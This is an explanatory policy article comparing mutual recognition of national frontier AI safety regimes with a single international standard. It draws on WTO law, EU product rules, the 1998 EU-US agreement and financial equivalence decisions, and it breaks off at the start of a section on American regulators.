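# Mutual recognition of national AI safety regimes or a single international standard

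## What does it mean for states to recognize each other's AI safety rules?

Some governments now decide, in law or in practice, whether a developer may release its most capable AI models. A developer that wants to offer one model in several countries may therefore need several approvals under several sets of rules. Governments can reduce this duplication in two broad ways. They can adopt a common standard, a single set of safety requirements that all of them put into force. Or they can agree to mutual recognition, where each state keeps its own rules and accepts the others' rules, approvals or test results in place of its own. Regulators of traded goods, banks, personal data and aircraft have long used such arrangements. For frontier AI, mutual recognition is still mostly a proposal.

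A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training compute, so the boundary shifts as the technology advances. Two states could therefore disagree about which models need approval before they compare their safety rules. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a study by Howell and Ifayemi for the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends for this reason that governments agree early on common thresholds for the models their rules cover.

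A licensing state is one whose approval a developer needs, in law or in practice, to build or release a frontier model. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the US advocacy group ARI, describes how the Trump administration in June 2026 effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme, although Congress had passed no licensing statute. The home state is the state that supervises the developer, and a host state is any state where the developer offers the model or people use it.

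### Rules, standards, assessments and licences

A rule is a binding requirement, such as a ban on releasing any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. A technical standard specifies how to do something, such as how many attempts a tester gets at the weapons questions and with what tools. ANSI (2022), the American standards institute, explains that in world trade law, standards are voluntary and "technical regulations" are mandatory. People who talk about an "international AI safety standard" usually don't distinguish between the two. A common standard between licensing states would consist of binding requirements, though it could refer to voluntary technical standards for details.

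Conformity assessment means showing that something meets a requirement. The term covers testing, inspection and certification, according to Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary. For a frontier model, this could mean tests for dangerous capabilities, an inspection of how the developer guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or an auditor's certificate. AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI models, whatever their official names) may do much of the testing.

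A licence is the decision that follows an assessment. A state can accept another's test report in full and still refuse the licence. Suppose testers find that a model completes one step in twenty of a simulated cyberattack. Two regulators may both believe the figure but disagree about whether it is tolerable.

### Four arrangements

States can combine these elements in four main ways, listed here from the one that needs the most agreement on the content of rules to the one that needs the least.

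Under a common standard, states agree on which dangers count, how much risk is too much and what evidence a developer must supply. Agreeing on these requirements does not settle who applies them. Three states with the same rules can each run their own licensing office, and those offices can reach different decisions.

A less demanding arrangement combines a minimum standard with mutual recognition. States agree on a level of protection that every participating regime must meet, leave each other free to go further at home, and accept approvals from any regime that meets the minimum. The European Union has worked this way for products such as machinery and toys. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) explains that EU law sets common safety objectives and leaves most technical detail to voluntary European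 standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a version for AI. A new international organization would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than firms or AI projects, and participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar scheme with a different penalty, under which a state without a certified regime for frontier AI could not import advanced chips.

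States can also recognize whole regimes as equivalent without writing shared minimum rules. Each state assesses whether the other's rules and enforcement achieve the same result as its own, even if the methods differ. The formal finding is called an equivalence determination, and financial regulators in particular use it. The state that makes the finding can later withdraw it.

In the most modest arrangement, states recognize only each other's test results. Each state applies its own rules and issues its own licences, but accepts tests done by bodies abroad. States usually arrange this through a mutual recognition agreement, a treaty under which they accept each other's conformity assessments and, more rarely, each other's rules. Under a typical agreement for goods, a laboratory in the exporting country tests the product against the importing country's requirements. Correia de Brito and colleagues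 stress that the importing country gives up none of its safety objectives and need not change its assessment procedures. For AI, a World Internet Conference report recommends that states start with exchanges on method and joint evaluations, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results".

An arrangement that needs little shared text can still be hard to reach. Recognizing another state's whole regime takes little joint drafting but a great deal of trust, because the host state stops checking for itself. For goods, Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two cases in which states recognize each other's rules, inside the EU and between Australia and New Zealand, compared with more than 130 agreements on conformity assessment. Both cases grew out of unusually deep economic integration. Howell and Ifayemi make a related distinction for AI between policy interoperability, where the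 provisions of different frameworks align, and institutional interoperability, where public bodies work similarly enough to recognize each other's functions. States could have a lot of one without much of the other.

### One developer, three licensing states

An imaginary developer, Kestrel, is based in the state of Arden and wants to release a new model there and in two host states, Belmar and Corvia. Arden requires a test of whether the model helps with biological weapons. Belmar requires a biological test and a test of cyberattack skills. Corvia requires both tests and an outside audit of how Kestrel protects the model's weights.

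With no arrangement in place, Kestrel prepares three safety files that differ in more than language and format. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that jurisdictions stress different things, such as capability thresholds, access controls or human oversight, and expect different kinds of evidence. That makes it hard to reuse one structured safety argument everywhere. Kestrel's model also goes through the biological test three times and the cyber test twice. The repeated tests may disagree, because the same model can yield different conclusions under different benchmarks and red-team tasks (exercises in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour), as the World Internet Conference report observes.

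| Arrangement | Safety files | Tests and audits | Licences | Who can stop the release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Three | Biological test three times, cyber test twice, security audit once | Three | Each state, on its own territory |
| Common standard | One | One set, which each state may repeat | Three, unless the states also share a licence | Each state, on its own territory |
| Minimum standard with recognition above it | One | The agreed minimum, plus anything Arden adds, once | One, from Arden | Arden; a host state only in an emergency or if Arden falls below the minimum |
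| Whole regimes recognized as equivalent | One | Biological test, once | One, from Arden | Arden; a host state only in an emergency or by withdrawing recognition |
| Test results only | Three | All the tests and audits that the three states require, carried out in Arden | Three | Each state, on its own territory |

Under the common standard, Kestrel writes one file and prepares for one set of tests, but Belmar's institute may still insist on running the tests itself, and any of the three states may still refuse approval. For one approval to cover all three, the states would also have to recognize each other's decisions or hand the decision to a joint authority.

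Under a minimum standard, the result depends on which tests the states choose to require. Suppose they agree on the biological and cyber tests. Arden must then add a cyber test to its own law before Belmar and Corvia will accept its licences. Corvia may keep its security audit for developers based in Corvia, but it can no longer demand one from Kestrel, so Corvia's own developers bear a cost that their foreign competitor avoids.

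Recognition of whole regimes costs Kestrel the least, but in this example it is the most dangerous option for the host states, because Arden never required a cyber test and so nobody runs one. A careful regulator in Belmar would for this reason refuse to call Arden's regime equivalent, or would make a cyber test a condition of doing so. Belmar would then, in effect, have written a minimum standard by itself and presented it to Arden.

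If the states recognize only test results, Kestrel avoids the repeat visits and the delay but gains little else, because it still has to satisfy three sets of rules. Where the three biological tests differ in method, an Arden laboratory may have to run three versions. Correia de Brito and colleagues likewise argue that, for goods, most of the cost of technical trade barriers comes from differences between rules, which ordinary agreements on testing do not remove.

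The last column of the table also overstates the host states' power. If Kestrel publishes the weights for anyone to download, people in Belmar can obtain the model whatever Belmar's regulator decides. A home state can also control what a host state learns before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and then reversed the request. If Arden had made such a request, Belmar would have had to either trust Arden's tests or refuse a model it had never examined.

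### One-sided or reciprocal, automatic or case by case

The example assumes that all three states recognize one another, but recognition can also run one way. Belmar may accept Arden's approvals while Arden still requires its own licence for every model from Belmar. Kestrel gains from this and Belmar's developers do not, but Belmar may still want it if it has few developers and would rather use its testing staff for other work. A government can start recognizing foreign approvals without a treaty. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, recommended that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible and keep the power to prevent harm directly in emergencies. They saw this as a step towards a system of mutual assurances, which no state can create alone.

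Recognition also varies in how much discretion it leaves the recognizing state. Under automatic recognition, a licence from Arden opens Belmar's market, and the burden is on Belmar to justify any exception. Case-by-case recognition reverses that burden, and Belmar decides whether to accept each approval or class of models. Correia de Brito and colleagues compare the two to the negative and positive lists used in trade negotiations. A negative list opens everything except what it names, while a positive list opens only what it names. They treat mutual recognition proper as a negative list, and therefore as the more ambitious approach. Automatic recognition carries over to Kestrel's next model, while under a case-by-case system the developer has to wait again without knowing whether Belmar will accept the model.

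### Why states want an arrangement, and what could go wrong

The most obvious reason for states to recognize each other's rules is to avoid repeating tests, which take up the time of scarce specialists in government and companies. Market access is nearly as obvious a reason, since a state with its own developers wants them to be able to sell abroad without starting again in each country. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) list trade and lower barriers for new firms among the reasons for consistent AI rules, and report that firms are unsure which frameworks to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance.

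Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that national approaches will not be enough, because AI can cause harm across borders. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

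Concerns about sovereignty can favour either approach. Governments that dislike writing their safety law jointly tend to find recognition attractive because it leaves their statutes unchanged. But a state that recognizes another's approvals lets the other state decide whether to approve a particular foreign model, and that may be the decision it most wants to keep. Under a common standard with separate national licences, each state keeps that decision but gives up control of the standard's text.

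The case for recognition over a single standard depends partly on whether it avoids deadlock. States that cannot agree on a rulebook might still accept each other's as good enough, and OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation* describes a general shift from complete harmonization towards more flexible options such as mutual recognition agreements. Current frontier AI laws also share features such as the published safety frameworks that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* takes as signs of an emerging consensus. But accepting another state's rules requires a judgement about its government's competence and honesty, which rivals may find no easier to reach than a common text.

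Recognition may also reward the weakest regime. If Belmar and Corvia accept Arden's licence, a developer in Corvia has a reason to move to Arden, and Corvia has a reason to drop its security audit to keep that developer. When countries keep loosening their rules in this way, it is called a race to the weakest regime. A single standard can also be weak. Howell and Ifayemi warn that efforts to align rules can settle on the lowest common denominator. But recognition adds the possibility of spillover harm, meaning harm that falls on countries other than the one whose rules allowed it. If criminals use Kestrel's model to attack hospitals in Belmar, Belmar bears the damage from a model that its own cyber test might have stopped.

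## How has recognition worked for traded goods?

Governments have recognized each other's product rules and tests since the 1970s, with results that differ sharply by product. A maker of telecoms equipment can often test once at home and sell abroad. For medicines, medical devices and cars, where a bad decision can kill people, governments have mostly refused recognition or taken decades to agree on it. A frontier model is more like a medicine than a telephone, so the failures are at least as relevant to AI as the successes.

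### What world trade law requires

The World Trade Organization (WTO) limits how much its members' product rules may restrict trade, mainly through its *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT agreement). The agreement lets each government choose its own level of protection, and Article 2.2 lists national security and human health among the legitimate aims of regulation. A regulation must not restrict trade more than its aim requires, given the risks of failing to achieve that aim.

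Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade favours common standards by requiring members to base their regulations on any relevant international standard that exists or is nearly complete, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose. Members also have an incentive to follow such standards, because under Article 2.5 a safety regulation that does so is presumed to create no unnecessary obstacle to trade, although another member may try to rebut this. If frontier models counted as products and an international body published a standard for testing whether they help with biological weapons, a state that wanted a different test would have to be ready to argue that the standard was ineffective or inappropriate for the state's purpose.

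The agreement requires much less on recognition of foreign rules. Under Article 2.7, members must "give positive consideration" to accepting each other's regulations as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that the foreign rules adequately fulfil the objectives of their own. The importing state decides whether it is satisfied, so it can consider the foreign rules in good faith and still refuse to accept them. *Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2004) points out that the article also does not address the countries a member chooses not to recognize, so a government can apparently pick its partners.

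The duty on test results is somewhat firmer. Article 6.1 requires members to accept the results of foreign conformity assessment "whenever possible", if they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give as much assurance as their own. Governments are expected to discuss first whether the foreign laboratories are competent. Article 6.3 is much weaker. It only encourages members "to be willing to enter into negotiations" on recognition agreements when another member asks.

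Food safety has a stricter rule. Under Article 4 of the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, known as the SPS agreement, an importing member "shall accept" different foreign measures as equivalent if the exporting member objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importer's level of protection. The exporting member must also give the importer's inspectors reasonable access. Governments have seldom granted this recognition, and members complained about this in a 2020 review of the agreement. One common explanation is that the proof costs too much, especially for developing countries. Another is that importing governments want to protect their own producers. A similar duty for frontier AI would quickly run into the problem of proof, because regulators have no agreed way to show that two different testing regimes give the same protection against, say,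 cyberattacks.

Perhaps neither agreement applies to a model that stays on its developer's servers. The SPS agreement deals with food, animals and plants, and the TBT agreement covers products and excludes services. When someone in Belmar types a question into Kestrel's website, Kestrel supplies a service rather than a product from Arden into Belmar, a form of trade covered by the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS). Downloadable model weights are a harder case because WTO members have never settled whether software delivered online is a good or a service.

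Article VII of the GATS allows but does not require a member to recognize licences granted in a particular country, either by agreement or on its own initiative. A member that does so takes on duties to other members. If it has signed an agreement, it must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate entry to it or to negotiate a comparable one. If it acted alone, it must let any other member try to show that its own licences deserve the same treatment. It must also tell the WTO about new negotiations early enough for other members to ask to take part.

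These duties could matter a great deal for AI. If the United States and Britain recognized each other's approvals of frontier models, China could ask for the chance to negotiate the same recognition, and refusing to negotiate at all would be hard to reconcile with Article VII. But China would have no right to an agreement. Cantore writes in *How Does it Feel to Be on Your Own?* that the article seems to let a member recognize some countries' standards and not others', so long as it does not abuse that freedom.

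Article VII of the GATS also fits frontier AI imperfectly. It concerns the licensing of service suppliers, while a frontier licence would often approve a particular model. A government that restricts models because of weapons risks would probably rely on the GATS security exception. Saluste (2025), in *Cross-Border 'Data Adequacy' Frameworks under GATS Article VII*, writes that governments do not use the article in practice.

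### Cassis de Dijon and the laws that grew around it

The European Union went much further than world trade law, starting with a court ruling in 1979. A German company had wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20% alcohol, but German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25%. The German government argued, among other things, that weak spirits could accustom people to drinking. The European Court of Justice rejected this and held that a product lawfully made and sold in one member state should in principle be free to enter the others. After the ruling, Germany had to justify applying its own rules to French producers.

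The court still lets a member state enforce its own rule against an import when necessary for a compelling purpose such as public health, consumer protection or fair trading. The EU treaty separately allows restrictions on health and safety grounds, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection. Chen and Mattoo call this exemption the central problem with the EU's approach, because a country with strict regulations can refuse to treat looser ones as equivalent. A safety regulator, however, would find the approach acceptable only because of this exemption.

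The exceptions meant that court rulings alone could not open the market for products with real hazards. The Cassis principle requires two countries' rules to pursue equivalent objectives, and Correia de Brito and colleagues note that judges often found it hard to determine whether they did. The EU therefore wrote common objectives into legislation, as it has done for machinery and toys, which removed the need to argue about whether national objectives were equivalent.

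The EU sets more of the rules centrally when products are more hazardous. For many lower-risk products, manufacturers declare for themselves that they meet the EU requirements. For riskier ones, an independent body must certify the product. In the highest-risk sectors, EU legislation tends to contain the detailed specifications too, and every member state follows identical approval procedures. Member states in these sectors have very few different rules left to recognise, and the EU has in effect adopted a common standard.

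That common standard has usually been fairly strict. Chen and Mattoo, citing the political scientist David Vogel, report that harmonized EU rules tended towards the high end of what member states had before, because rich and powerful members with strict rules pushed for them. Unlike licensing states, the EU also has a central body, the European Commission, that polices compliance, and a court that can overrule member states.

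Australia and New Zealand adopted the Cassis principle without creating a court to enforce it. Under their arrangement, a good that can legally be sold in one country can be sold in the other, and the two governments assume that their safety objectives are equivalent. To make this acceptable, they permanently exempt many goods, including medicines and other therapeutic goods, hazardous substances, road vehicles and gas appliances. A single government can also temporarily suspend recognition for a product. Ministers must then decide whether a common standard should apply, and a two-thirds majority can impose one on every government. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that governments often banned consumer products without starting this process, which made the bans unenforceable. Australia eventually moved such bans to the national level.

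Close ties between countries do not seem to be enough to produce mutual recognition. The United States and Canada were each other's largest trading partner in goods, and their conditions were much like those of Australia and New Zealand, but the US-Canada free trade agreement did not attempt mutual recognition. Correia de Brito and colleagues suggest that Australia's drive to raise productivity by removing barriers between its own states explains the difference. If they are right, friendly relations between AI regulators would not lead to recognition unless their governments also had domestic reasons to want it.

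### Who checks the testers?

A foreign test certificate is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell whether the laboratory is competent. In most countries, an accreditation body assesses laboratories and certifiers against international standards and confirms which kinds of work they are competent to do. Belmar's regulator could then rely on an accredited laboratory in Arden, as long as it trusts Arden's accreditation body.

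Accreditation bodies build that trust by examining each other. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) has organized these examinations for bodies that accredit laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for those that accredit certifiers. Assessors from other countries visit the applicant, review its procedures and watch its staff carry out a real assessment. If the applicant passes, it signs an arrangement under which the members treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. Its peers re-examine it periodically.

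These arrangements are private and voluntary, and Correia de Brito and colleagues stress that they create no obligations for governments, so a regulator can ignore them. But a willing regulator can rely on them, and under Article 6.1 of the TBT agreement, governments are to take accreditation into account as an indication of competence. Governments that recognize each other's evaluations of IT security products use similar peer checks. Under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, foreign testing bodies may also be authorized to carry out assessments if their country has an agreement with the EU.

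The EU also has rules to limit the risks when certifiers compete for customers. Each member state may have only one national accreditation body, which must be not-for-profit and may not compete with its counterparts elsewhere. Certifiers compete across the EU, but they can't shop around for a lenient accreditor. The United States allows several accreditation bodies, provided they submit to peer review.

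For frontier AI, the tests themselves are likely to be the weak point. An accreditor can establish that a laboratory follows a method properly and gets consistent results, but cannot make up for the lack of a settled method. Even if assessors confirmed that Arden's institute runs its biological-weapons test exactly as written, Belmar might still doubt that the test measures the danger.

### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

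The largest early attempt by major powers to recognize each other's product tests was an agreement between the US and the EU. It began because US exporters feared they would fall behind as EU members removed barriers among themselves to create the single market. Business leaders on both sides lobbied for "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere", and some estimates put the savings above $1.5 billion. Negotiators finished the text in 1997, and the two sides signed it in May 1998.

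The agreement was narrower than the slogan suggested. It covered only tests and inspections and left each side's standards unchanged. Under its preamble, in the text published by the US standards agency NIST (1998), each party recognizes the other's procedures on the condition that they provide assurance equivalent to its own. Six annexes covered different sectors, each with a transition period in which regulators were supposed to build confidence in one another. Correia de Brito and colleagues traced what happened to the annexes.

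| Annex | Transition period | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | Began working in December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | 24 months | Began working in December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | 18 months | Worked from June 2000, out of use since 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never worked |
| Medical devices | Three years, then two more | Never worked, defunct in 2003 |
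| Drug-factory inspections | Three years | Never worked in its original form |

Three of the agreement's six annexes worked, but they covered only about 20% by value of the trade it was meant to help, excluding boats.

Telecoms equipment was the easiest case. The industry was becoming a single world market that relied increasingly on international standards, and by June 2001 the United States had designated 23 testing bodies for it. In 1998 the EU had relaxed its law to let manufacturers declare conformity themselves, which made the telecoms annex less important to American exporters just as it came into force.

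The boat annex worked legally, but hardly anyone wanted it because American boat builders had long-standing arrangements with European certifiers and saw no reason to switch. Then the EU revised its law to cover noise and emissions as well as safety. The annex covered only safety, and it fell out of use. An agreement on frontier AI would be far more vulnerable to this kind of failure because governments are still deciding which dangers their rules should cover.

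In electrical safety, the two sides disagreed about who should inspect the laboratories. The annex told OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, to rely on European authorities for site visits. Fifteen EU member states put forward laboratories, many with paperwork in languages other than English, and the EU side had accepted the applications without much review. OSHA rejected several applications and insisted on visiting the laboratories itself. From October 2000 it also charged for the work. European officials thought this broke the spirit of the agreement. They already resented the annex as one-sided because American manufacturers could sell in Europe on their own declaration, while European manufacturers needed approval through OSHA's system.

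Some of this was probably bureaucratic obstruction, and Correia de Brito and colleagues think a properly functioning joint committee could have solved the language problem. But OSHA would have had to answer for any dangerous equipment that reached American workplaces, and it had been asked to trust laboratories that nobody seemed to have examined closely.

Medical devices and medicines raised the same difficulty with higher stakes. According to the FDA (1998), the US drug and device regulator, the device annex covered reports on manufacturers' quality systems and some product evaluations, while the medicines annex covered inspections of how factories make drugs. The two sides could not agree on a single definition of good manufacturing practice, so they printed both and promised to return to the subject. The FDA also had to judge whether each EU member state's inspectorate was equivalent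 to its own. This required reviewing each country's laws and practices, with joint training and inspections, and the agency said it lacked the resources. One official said the agency had "refused to compromise its mission of protecting health for balance of trade purposes".

Trade negotiators had made this worse by bundling the sectors. The EU wanted the harder annexes included to balance each side's concessions, and those were the ones that failed. Regulators who had not wanted recognition then had to carry it out.

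In 2004 the two sides agreed to accept each other's certificates for some 49 types of ships' equipment without further testing. They could do this because both already applied the rules of the International Maritime Organisation, the UN body for shipping, and the agreement was relatively easy to conclude. In the same year the European Commission reviewed its experience with several countries and decided that recognition agreements were no longer worth negotiating unless the parties' rules were already aligned.

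### Why drug inspections took until 2019

The medicines annex eventually worked, after both the law and the method changed. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to rely on inspections by foreign regulators that it judged capable. From 2014 FDA staff observed the EU's own audits of national inspectorates, which let them see how each one worked in practice. The two sides agreed on a new annex in early 2017, and it took effect that November with eight member states. The FDA added the others as it finished assessing them, ending with Slovakia in July 2019, 22 years after negotiators completed the original text.

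Both regulators also had a stronger motive by then, because more and more medicines and ingredients came from factories in countries such as India and China. An inspector who no longer had to repeat a colleague's visit in Ireland or New Jersey could inspect one of those factories instead. Recognition between AI safety institutes could likewise free scarce experts to work where they are needed more, which is one of the better arguments for it.

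The FDA and its European counterparts recognize each other's factory inspections but decide separately whether to approve a medicine. The nearest equivalent for Kestrel would be for Belmar to accept Arden's inspection of how the company guards its model's weights, but decide for itself whether to allow the release.

### The 2025 commitment on cars

In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU and the United States said they intended to recognize each other's car standards. This was much more ambitious than the 1998 agreement, because it concerned the rules themselves, in a sector with serious hazards. The two regulatory systems differ in method as well as content. In the EU, a public authority approves each type of car before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, and the regulator checks afterwards and can order recalls.

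The European Transport Safety Council and other safety groups objected that recognition would let in vehicles that lack protections required in Europe, including designs that reduce injuries to pedestrians. They pointed out that road deaths had fallen by about a third in the EU since 2010 but had risen in the United States. The comparison does not isolate the effect of car standards, since roads, speeds and driving habits also differ. But the concern about pedestrians is hard to answer by appealing to consumer choice, because pedestrians don't choose the cars other people drive.

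In its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), TACD, a coalition of American and European consumer organizations, restated its position that governments should not use mutual recognition in sensitive sectors involving public health, safety or the environment. It also wanted the countries involved to have equally strong consumer safeguards, including rules on corporate liability. Applied strictly, these conditions would rule out mutual recognition for frontier AI.

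The joint statement was a political declaration and did not by itself change vehicle law on either side. Carrying it out in full would require the EU to admit cars that no public authority had approved before sale, and the United States to admit cars built to European rules instead of American ones.

### What recognition has done for trade

Chen and Mattoo made the most detailed comparison of recognition with harmonization. They used data on manufacturing trade among 42 countries from 1986 to 2001 and recorded which industries each EU harmonization directive or recognition agreement affected. They estimated how trade between pairs of countries changed, controlling for conditions in each exporting and importing industry in each year and for lasting ties between the two countries. The table shows their 2004 estimates as percentages.

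| Measure | Imports of participants from each other | Imports from outside countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each harmonization directive | Up 32% | Up 10% |
| Recognition agreement open to goods made elsewhere | Up 89% | Up 118% |
| Recognition agreement limited to goods made by participants | Up about tenfold | Down 38% |

The much larger effects shown for recognition are not directly comparable with the figure for harmonization, which is the effect of only one directive. Several directives may apply to the same industry. If each adds the same amount, as the paper assumes, three directives would raise trade among participants by about 128%, more than under an open recognition agreement. Chen and Mattoo also suggest that the tenfold increase may have started from a trivial amount of trade in the affected industries.

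I would put even less weight on the recognition figures because of their timing.

The data end in 2001, only a year after the telecoms annex of the EU-US agreement began to work, and half of that agreement's annexes never worked. A later version, *Regionalism in Standards* (2008), still finds that recognition promotes trade more uniformly than harmonization, unless the agreement excludes goods made outside the member countries.

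Other studies differ on whether harmonizing standards or recognizing foreign ones increases trade more. As Correia de Brito and colleagues describe it, a 2012 paper by Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha found that trade agreements with commitments on technical barriers raised trade by about 7%. Harmonization increased trade more than recognition did for standards, but recognition did better for conformity assessment. In another version of the paper, Orefice and colleagues found that recognition had the larger effect overall, which they attributed to conformity assessment. Both versions suggest that accepting foreign tests increases trade.

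The savings from accepting another country's tests are probably modest. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite an estimate that regulatory barriers add 21.5% to the cost of American goods exports to the EU and 25.4% to the cost of European exports to the United States. They think duplicate testing accounts for no more than a few percentage points of this. Evidence from telecoms equipment supports their view, since estimated barriers there stayed at around 20% even with a recognition agreement that worked well. But these figures leave out the effects of delay, and a few months' delay could matter more to a frontier developer than the price of the tests.

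Harmonization and recognition also affect outsiders differently. Chen and Mattoo estimate that each harmonization directive raised imports from developed countries outside the agreement by 34% and cut imports from developing countries by 16%. They think firms in poorer countries find stricter standards more expensive to meet. Open recognition agreements helped both groups, because a firm could meet the cheapest standard and then sell throughout the member countries.

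For that reason Chen and Mattoo treat recognition of rules as having the same effects as harmonizing to the least strict standard in the group. Mattoo later recommended recognition on these grounds for a possible EU-US trade deal. Where the two sides did harmonize, he wanted them to adopt the less strict standard unless credible evidence showed that it was inadequate.

That is reasonable advice for many consumer goods. Most of the EU directives in the study protect the person who uses the product, and if a weak standard lets through a bad toaster, the damage is mostly local and the importing country can order a recall. The advice is much riskier for a model that could help someone attack a hospital in a third country, because the attack might be the first evidence that the standard was too weak. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that existing recognition agreements have little, if anything,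 to do with managing risks across borders.

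## How do financial and data-protection authorities judge a foreign regime?

Financial regulators must consider cross-border harm when they recognize a foreign regime, because a bank that fails in one country can pass its losses to customers and other banks abroad within days. The European Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019) calls the EU's procedure "primarily a risk management exercise". In an earlier staff paper, *EU equivalence decisions in financial services policy* (2017), the Commission denied that the procedure was a vehicle for liberalising trade. This concern with cross-border risk makes finance a closer precedent for frontier AI than telephones or boats.

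Financial regulators mostly rely on equivalence determinations, which one state makes alone and can withdraw. The EU judges other countries' data-protection laws in much the same way, except that its highest court has twice struck down such a decision.

### An EU equivalence decision, step by step

The European Commission may declare foreign financial rules equivalent only where an EU law gives it that power. In 2019 about 40 provisions in 17 laws did so, and the Commission had used them for more than 280 decisions covering over 30 countries. According to its *What the EU is doing and why*, the Commission must check that the foreign rules are legally binding, that the authorities supervise firms effectively, and that the results match those of the EU's own rules. A country that passes these checks still has no right to a favourable decision. The Commission also considers matters such as sanctions,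 money laundering and tax, and can decline to assess a country.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/377* (2016), which concerns American clearing houses, is a good example of the reasoning. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a derivative (a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat) and pays if either of them defaults. To protect itself, it collects collateral, called margin, from its member banks and brokers. If a large clearing house ran out of money, members in many countries would lose money at the same time.

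The legal basis was Article 25(6) of the EU's 2012 regulation on derivatives, which required the United States to have binding rules, effective supervision and its own system for recognizing foreign clearing houses. In September 2013, technical advice from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, identified several differences between American and EU rules. The Commission then went through the differences one by one, asking whether American clearing houses would expose European members to more risk than European ones did.

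| Subject | EU rule | US rule | Commission's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin on members' own exchange-traded positions | Covers two days of price movements | Covers one day | Clearing house must cover two days |
| Margin on their clients' exchange-traded positions | Two days, usually with clients' positions offset against each other | One day, with each client's position counted separately | Accepted |
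| Preventing sudden jumps in margin during a crisis | One of three specified methods | No specific requirement | Clearing house must adopt an equivalent method |
| Funds to survive defaults by members | Enough for the two largest exposures | Enough for the two largest at some clearing houses only | Clearing house must cover the two largest |
| Cash and other liquid resources | Enough for the two largest exposures | Enough for the largest, plus a procedure for covering any shortfall | Accepted |

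The treatment of clients' margin is an example of comparing outcomes. Suppose one client of a broker has bet that interest rates will rise and another that they will fall. If the clearing house may offset the two bets, it collects little margin from the broker. American rules required it to collect margin on both, and the Commission judged that this made up for the shorter period. No similar rule covered members' own positions, so the Commission insisted on two days for those.

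The Commission required each clearing house to put the missing protections into its own internal rules, which became legally binding once the American regulator approved them, instead of asking the United States to change its law. Belmar could try the same with Kestrel. Arden's law requires no cyber test, but Belmar could recognize Arden's licences only for developers that commit to such a test in their own safety frameworks. This would work only if Arden's regulator had the power and the will to enforce those commitments.

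Representatives of the member states had to vote for the decision before the Commission could adopt it. After the decision, each American clearing house still had to apply to ESMA for recognition. ESMA checked the clearing house's internal rules and could later withdraw recognition.

The Commission looks more closely at countries whose firms Europeans use heavily, because a mistake about them would do more damage. A similar policy for frontier AI would scrutinize most closely the states where the leading developers are based, and those states would also be the hardest to refuse.

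### Monitoring and withdrawal

An equivalence decision can become outdated when either side changes its rules. The Commission and the EU's financial regulators are supposed to watch for this, but they have often done so remotely. In December 2025 the EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), described its review of the 26 jurisdictions whose bank supervision the EU treats as equivalent, among them the United States, China and Saudi Arabia. It sent each a questionnaire and relied mainly on their self-assessments, supplemented by desk research. It did not independently verify the answers or visit any jurisdiction to see how supervisors enforced the rules. This was the first review to cover every jurisdiction on the list, which dates from 2014.

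Such light monitoring may be tolerable for these decisions, which mainly let EU banks hold less capital against their exposures in the countries concerned. It would be a poor basis for letting a foreign regulator approve frontier models. Questionnaire answers can show that a regulator has a testing rule, but they are weak evidence of whether its staff would block a popular model from a national champion. EU authorities have sometimes gone further, as when the EU's insurance regulator carried out an on-site assessment in Bermuda.

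The Commission can suspend or withdraw a decision at any time. In 2013 the EU tightened its law on credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore no longer met the standard, and they chose not to change their laws because too little business depended on recognition. The Commission continued to recognize their regimes until July 2019, when it repealed decisions for the first time. It renewed its decisions for Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States. A state that recognizes another's AI safety regime would need to respond much faster than that, because the capabilities of frontier models change enough in six months to make last year's tests inadequate.

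### How American regulators accept some foreign rules and keep others

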